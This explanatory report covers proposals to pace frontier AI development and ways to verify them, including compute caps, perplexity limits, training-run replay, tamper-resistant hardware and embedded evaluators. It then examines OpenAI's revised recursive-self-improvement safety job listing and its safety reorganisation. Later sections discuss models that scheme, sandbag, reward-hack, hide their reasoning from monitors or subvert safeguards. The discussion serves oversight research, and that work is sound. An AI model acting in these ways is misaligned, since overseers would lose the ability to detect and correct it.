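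Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted policies like the Preparedness Framework to become industry-wide safety requirements that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also favoured coordinated slowdowns when researchers need time to build confidence in their safety measures.

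Three days later the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these figures were his beliefs and did not come from a model. He thought that only domestic and international coordination could make the risk acceptable. Some of the industry's staff agreed, and according to Clark, about 1,337 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

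### What could an agreement limit?

#### Computing power

Training a model takes a huge number of simple arithmetic operations, so an agreement could cap the number in any one training run. Such a cap is attractive because the chips needed for training are expensive and use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. But a fixed cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^26 a year earlier.

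The table shows how quickly a fixed limit would weaken. The last column assumes chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work 40% of the time.

| Years after the limit is set | What 10^26 operations would have taken at the start | Operations needed to match the original 10^26 run | Chips needed to do that in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
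| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

A regulator could cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year to keep pace, but would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, including many that do ordinary work.

A limit of 10^26 operations would already miss many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records.

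Sam McCandlish said that relying on the training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish thought might affect Anthropic more than most developers. If the sixfold trend continued, it would take only about 15 months for models below the new threshold to become as capable as those the old one had allowed.

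In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure means the strongest Claude models could have used more computing power. A limit on computing power might therefore still catch the most dangerous models, but only until the same abilities needed less of it.

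#### Capabilities

An agreement could instead limit what models can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to build models with a perplexity below a given level until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

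OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, 0.76 to 47%, and 0.70 to just under 50%. Such small differences could matter a great deal, so companies would need to measure them the same way, but they now test their models on different text.

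Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but thought a complete set of rules would have to make up for such drawbacks. He also warned that limiting only pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks.

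A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so the model scores as a terrible predictor. Auditors would easily spot this trick but would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve.

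#### Pace and automation

An agreement could also control how soon a new model can help build the next one. Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A stricter agreement might cap the share of research that AI does. Counting operations would not reveal a breach of either rule. Inspectors would need to know who or what had done the research, and even companies struggle to measure that for their own research.

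### Why promises are not enough

A company might break an agreement to overtake rivals that keep it, or because it suspects that they are breaking it too.

Anthropic's slowdown shows how little outsiders can see. In November 2026 the company said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

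The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus and a false statement there carries legal risk. A promise becomes more credible when someone can punish a company for breaking it, but punishment requires evidence. Reuters noted that Pachocki's perplexity proposal did not specify who would verify the limits, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

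Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that a company's declared computing work follows the rules and that it has no undeclared work. Even a perfect inspection of one model is of little use if the company is secretly training another. Their report covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the sixfold rate, the run in the table would need fewer than a thousand chips after two years, so it could fall outside that scope.

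### Counting chips and electricity

Inspectors can compare the work that a company's chips could have done with the work the company declares. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 of the chips assumed in the table. In 100 days, they could perform about 6.9 × 10^25 useful operations. If the company declares runs totalling 5 × 10^25, inspectors would ask about the other 1.9 × 10^25.

Power meters help to show whether the chips were idle. Their readings reveal relatively little about a company, mainly the size of its data centre and how busy it is, though a rival could learn something from both. Inspectors also can't learn much from them about what the chips were doing. If the readings left a 10% uncertainty in the total number of operations, a company could hide nearly 7 × 10^24 of them. A year later, at the sixfold rate of improvement, that many operations could achieve what about 4 × 10^25 operations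 achieve now.

A more serious evasion would be to use a secret data centre, or many chips spread across many places. Intelligence agencies could look for these, and satellite images could help. The agencies' methods already exist, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well they would work. Suitable meters still need to be developed, as do models that predict a workload's power use accurately enough.

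### Replaying parts of a training run

A company can show that a model came from a declared training run by keeping records that an inspector can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which inspectors compare logs from a sample of chips with a transcript of the training. The transcript would include the training data and saved copies of the model's weights. An inspector could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether it produces the next copy.

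Inspectors would not need to repeat the whole run. If a company falsified a fraction *f* of the stretches and inspectors replayed *k* at random, their chance of catching at least one false stretch would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the stretches were false, replaying 100 of them would catch the company 63% of the time, and replaying 300 would catch it 95% of the time. If the full run had 100,000 stretches, replaying 300 would take about 0.3% of the original computing.

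Replaying training does not always give exactly the same numbers, even when nobody has cheated, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 0.8 to 100 gives 101. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training, therefore compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and accepts differences that normally occur without cheating. Someone who cheats could try to keep their changes small enough to fall within that margin.

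Someone could also invent data or code that replays correctly but conceals what the run was for. Baker and colleagues list testing for such fakes among the problems researchers still have to solve. Replay also provides no information about a run that the company never declared.

#### Keeping the records secret

The records would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, including its weights, data and training methods. Shavit proposed replaying them on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check fine-tuning that a provider has done for them. The customer repeats selected blocks of the calculation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that limits what even the machine's owner can see, and compares the results with the provider's records. An inspector might be able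 to use the same method, but both sides would have to trust the maker of the hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the secret data used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours such proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip maker, but it describes the large amount of computation they need as the main obstacle. *OVIG* says they need too much computation for the routine training of large models. Replay needs much less, but it gives only a probability that the company is honest.

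### Tamper-resistant hardware

Hardware could record what a cluster does, so that nobody would have to rely on the company's own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design, FlexHEG, which puts a separate processor and the AI chip together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would count the chip's operations and keep digital fingerprints of the training data. With complete records, a company might be able to prove that it had not carried out a forbidden type of training.

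Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture all of this traffic, so that inspectors could later look for any that does not match the declared work. Someone would still have to decide which work an agreement should allow.

Captured traffic could include a model's weights, so spies could steal them from a badly designed device. An operator might route data around the device, open its enclosure or persuade a manufacturer to add a secret weakness. Each side would therefore want to examine the hardware before installing it, and neither would want to rely on components the other had made.

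Some AI chips already have security features that could help, but these were designed to protect the chips' owners from attackers, and verification has to work even when the owner is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that companies will be able to fit some external devices to existing chips, but insecure chips might need to be replaced before inspectors could rely on built-in features. FlexHEG still needs research, and the cable-monitoring device is a schematic design.

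Hardware could also enforce an agreement by blocking a large training run from starting without several parties' cryptographic approval. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party stops responding.

### Outside evaluators

People inside a company can check things that chips cannot record, such as whether staff really decide what to research. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic, which then redacted much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

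Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would report incidents and track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee Anthropic's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI has also said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

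This is probably the most useful method for an agreement on research automation, and companies can start using it now. It also exposes the most secrets, because evaluators who learn how a model was trained will still know after they leave. A company could move prohibited work to systems the evaluators cannot see. Evaluators who rely on the company's goodwill for access may hesitate to accuse it of cheating. An agreement that guaranteed their access would make their reports more credible.

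### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement. A programme could protect and reward staff who report violations, and give them a private channel for doing so. It could limit reports to breaches of the agreement, which would expose fewer secrets than letting inspectors search a company's files.

Whether anyone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 100 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 33%. The real chances would not be independent, because a company would choose its most loyal staff for secret work, and a government that was breaking a treaty might threaten them.

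Recursive self-improvement would weaken this method, because a large secret training project that now needs many engineers might need very few once automated. Inspectors could also interview staff, but interviews would become less useful as fewer people knew about the project. The technical methods would therefore matter more as AI took over research, and companies would have to install them before that happened.

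### Are agreements unworkable or undesirable?

An agreement would not be worth signing if a rival stayed outside it, even if compliance could be verified perfectly. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She attributes much of their reluctance to anxiety about China, and thinks a larger lead would not necessarily relieve that anxiety.

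ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American development slowed, they would have less to copy, so the United States might keep its lead even if China promised nothing. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, American companies could begin with an agreement among themselves.

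Other critics object to the power that enforcement would create. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but ignored how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expected the largest companies to write rules that kept out competitors. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power, as well as expose sensitive information and hinder innovation. They want several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through hardware.

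A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Researchers might keep finding better algorithms that companies were not allowed to use in large training runs, and those algorithms could quickly come into use if the agreement collapsed or someone stole them. Larsen and colleagues accept this danger, but argue that a delay is harmful only if the later jump does more damage than the extra time prevents. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, but that restriction would be much harder to check than a limit on training runs because a new idea may need only a small experiment.

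Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend computer systems against other people's AI, since attackers may ignore any agreement. An agreement could exempt defensive work, but the same model can find security flaws to repair or to exploit. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model was for, and they couldn't learn that from a power meter or by replaying a training run.

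## What became of the role and the team after May 2026?

OpenAI rewrote much of the listing after May but kept the verification task word for word. The new version focused less on attackers and more on models that go wrong on their own, and it offered higher pay. A job board still carried the listing in November. By then, the head of Preparedness had left that post to work on recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI had denied a report that it had disbanded the team.

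### How OpenAI rewrote the job

By 19 June, Built In San Francisco was showing a version of the listing with a new title and seven focus areas instead of five. By mid-October, OpenAI's own careers page had a third version, with the same seven areas but a different salary, location and statement of purpose.

| | May | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness | Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety |
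| Location | San Francisco | San Francisco | San Francisco and London |
| Base salary | $295,000–$445,000 | $295,000–$445,000 | $380,000–$500,000 |
| What to prepare for | Recursive self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement | Accelerated AI development, which "may culminate in" recursive self-improvement |
| Focus areas | Five | Seven | Seven |
| Example of a project | Monitors for data poisoning | Monitors for data poisoning | Stress tests of monitors for scheming |

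OpenAI kept three areas from the May listing: model behaviour science, verification, and measuring how far AI had automated the work of technical staff. It dropped data poisoning and the tools for reading activations, and added scalable oversight, automated auditing, "rigorous monitorability", and safety cases.

It also cut its suggestion that the measurement combine time horizon, spending and staff surveys, and gave no reason. The company had other measures of its own by September, when Fortune reported on its count of agent-workdays.

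### What the new tasks involve

Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work people can no longer judge well by themselves. A person can't read through and check a research project that a thousand agents finished overnight, as they could a ten-line program. One approach is to have other models examine the work while people check a sample of it. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude agents a problem from this field, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. OpenAI wanted methods that would still work on models with superhuman abilities, and a way to move to them from its existing monitoring.

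In automated auditing, AI systems search for misalignment in other models. OpenAI described two uses for it: sifting through records of real use for the worst behaviour, and provoking rare but severe failures before release.

Rare failures are hard to find by hand. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The tester would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. But if users had 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. An automated auditor can run far more tests than a person can, and can concentrate on the situations most likely to trigger the failure.

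Monitorability is how easily an observer can tell that a model is misbehaving. OpenAI wanted the researcher to attack OpenAI's own measurements of several kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, sandbagging and scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards its own. The researcher would also prepare for the possibility that a model's written reasoning stops being useful to monitors. The June text included this possibility before Pachocki warned publicly about it in September.

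It is odd, then, that OpenAI removed the work on activations, since reading them is one of the main alternatives if written reasoning fails. Another team may have taken it on. In November the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board was also listing an OpenAI vacancy for a "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside models.

OpenAI also expanded the work on model behaviour. In May, the researcher would have measured whether a model's safety abilities lagged behind its dangerous ones. From June, the researcher might also train models to narrow that gap, or build model organisms with kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's released models did not yet show.

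### A return to the March job

The new tasks resemble those in the March version, where OpenAI asked for tests of its safeguards against reward hacking, sandbagging and models that evade their monitors. These subjects had mostly disappeared from the May text, where OpenAI wrote more about measurement and security. In June OpenAI in effect restored the March problems, but kept recursive self-improvement as the reason for working on them, along with the loose entry requirements from May.

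OpenAI gradually removed references to attackers from the listing. In June it no longer listed data poisoning as a focus area but still gave it as an example project. By October it had removed that example too and changed the aim "prepare for future security threats" to "prepare for future misalignment threats". In its description of the team, OpenAI replaced "misuse safeguards" with "misalignment safeguards" and seems to have deleted "security measures" without repairing the sentence, which now reads "Keeping misalignment safeguards, alignment tools, and on track".

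OpenAI may still be worried about poisoned data and may have passed the problem to its security staff, who can control access to training data. But if nobody took it over, the company lost a planned defence against a danger that could grow as models write more of their successors' training data.

The work also became more practical. Under the May listing, the researcher would build "scrappy prototypes" and improve them. In later versions, the researcher would keep improving them until they were an established part of OpenAI's safety systems, and the team would use its findings to change models already in use. By October, the job also included explaining the work to people outside the company.

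The phrase "accelerated AI development, which may culminate in recursive self-improvement" makes recursive self-improvement a possible end point, so the researcher would have accelerated development to prepare for even if recursive self-improvement never arrives. The listing uses the term more narrowly than *Research acceleration*, where OpenAI defines it so broadly that the acceleration itself would already count.

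The bottom of the salary range rose by 29% and the top by 12%, to match the range for the team's cybersecurity job. OpenAI gave the range only in dollars and said that pay could vary with location, so someone in London might earn a different amount.

### What is a safety case?

The last of the new tasks was "maintaining and strengthening RSI safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The author divides a main claim into smaller claims that together support it and gives evidence for each, so a reader can see which evidence the conclusion depends on and challenge it. The words "maintaining and strengthening" imply that OpenAI had already written some safety cases by June.

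Apollo Research's work at OpenAI gives an idea of the form. On 16 November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as writing that the assessments would complement "our safety cases". Apollo is to test four claims:

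1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong evaluations, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, so the claims are not separate reasons for confidence. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test result and a clean record inside the company are weaker evidence.

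Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would subvert its safeguards. A model that would do so has a 50% chance of getting through the evaluations and a 50% chance of going unnoticed in internal use, while a harmless model always passes both. If those two chances are independent, the dangerous model passes both 25% of the time. After a clean result on both, the remaining risk is

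(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%

But if the same skill, such as hiding its reasoning, gets the model through both checks, it passes both 50% of the time and the remaining risk is 5.3%. An author who treated the checks as independent would estimate the risk at about half that.

A safety case for recursive self-improvement has to cover what a model might do to its successor as well as what the model does itself. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. If a case takes three months to assemble and a new model arrives every month, the company will be relying on a case for a model three generations old. And if AI does most of the company's research, it may also produce much of the evidence for its own safety.

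A safety case also can't address a danger its author never considered. OpenAI acknowledged this by asking for someone to find "blindspots" in its planned protections. Outsiders can help too, since a company has an interest in believing its own argument.

Six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

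### One vacancy or several?

Different versions of the listing appeared on job boards at the same time for weeks. For example, Sonara had OpenAI's rewritten text on 5 July, but another board still had the May text on 15 July.

Some job boards may have been slow to update. This is more likely than OpenAI advertising more than one vacancy, because it seems to have kept rewriting the one it opened in March. A single listing can also lead to several hires, and OpenAI asked for "executors" in every version from May onwards, so the number of listings is weak evidence of how many people it wanted.

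The dates of the changes are uncertain too. The copy saved on 19 June was labelled "Reposted 24 Days Ago", which points to 26 May, within four days of the Business Insider story. If the new text went up that day, most people who read about the job were reading about a description that OpenAI was already replacing. But the job board could have updated the text later without changing the label. OpenAI had raised the pay by 15 October, possibly months earlier.

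### Did OpenAI fill the job?

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI hired anyone through the listing. The latest dated sign that the job was open is from 9 November, six months after the May version appeared, when the Effective Altruism board still showed the vacancy. This is weak evidence, because a board can keep a listing up after the employer has closed it, and it does not show whether OpenAI was still recruiting in December.

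The advertisement may have run for a long time because OpenAI struggled to find suitable people, since the role required judgement that is hard to recognise in an applicant. OpenAI might equally have hired several people and wanted more. Adding London suggests that it wanted a larger pool of candidates, which fits both explanations.

The Next Web reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, had moved to a job on the implications of recursive self-improvement. It described the new job as narrower and probably harder. He was already an employee, so his move did not fill the advertised vacancy. OpenAI has not explained how his work relates to that of the researchers it was recruiting, or whether he would manage them.

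### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Scandinaro's move was part of a larger reorganisation. In July, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

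In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Many outlets repeated the story. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who defended the changes, saying they would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also cited a source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

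"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to Engadget and to ETV Bharat, which retitled its story *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that, as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web left its article unchanged, put OpenAI's denial above it, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

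The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, the work continues under separate senior people responsible for different risks. The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether these people still form a team. OpenAI has named no successor to Scandinaro, so Preparedness seems to have stopped being a team if that requires a leader whose only job is to run it. It is still a team if specialists need only share a purpose and report to the same executive.

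OpenAI's careers page partly supports the company's side. In October it still included the line "Preparedness is hiring" and described the team in the present tense. But companies often leave such descriptions unchanged, and OpenAI may have written this one before the reorganisation.

The arrangement after July 2026 looks much like a return to that of April 2025, when several teams shared the preparedness work without a single head.

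The reorganisation still came at an awkward time. One of the team's three duties was maintaining the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had to overhaul in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original out of date for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI's safety staff had also lost other experienced leaders besides Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, along with his.

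OpenAI had already closed several teams. It dissolved Superalignment, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October, and Achiam's old team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, but that count leaves out Mission Alignment, which appears in the outlet's own July article. This history helps explain why reporters readily believed the Financial Times, but it is not evidence about what happened in July.

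### Should one team do this work?

Critics of the July reorganisation argued that a separate safety team has more power to delay or block a product than safety staff who report to a head of research. A single team can also compare risks that specialists might consider separately. For example, a cybersecurity expert may judge that a model can break into computers, and a self-improvement expert that it can do research, without either noticing that the same model could tamper with the code that trains its successor. The Next Web added that regulators, reporters and staff could hold a named team to account for its decisions.

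Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the change because he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may learn about a problem only when a model is nearly finished, and other staff may not act on its warnings. The Next Web, which was generally critical of the change, acknowledged that many security organisations had moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. The later versions of the job fit this approach, since the researcher would build safeguards into systems that other teams run.

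OpenAI's later actions give the dispersed arrangement some support. In August, after the team had supposedly gone, OpenAI slowed work on a model because of its cyber capabilities. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. So people at OpenAI were still assessing models and reporting unwelcome results. But it is unclear who made either decision, and neither required the company to stop automating its research.

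Independence matters most for self-improvement, because a warning about automated research could take away a tool that the researchers use every day, while a warning about biological risk may delay a product. OpenAI's listing for its Recursive Self-Improvement team, which builds that tool, places the team in Research, and since July the safety staff have reported to an executive who is also responsible for research. Jain oversees all the specialists and could still combine the separate assessments, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work. In its August statement, the company mentioned a leader for self-improvement but didn't name the person.
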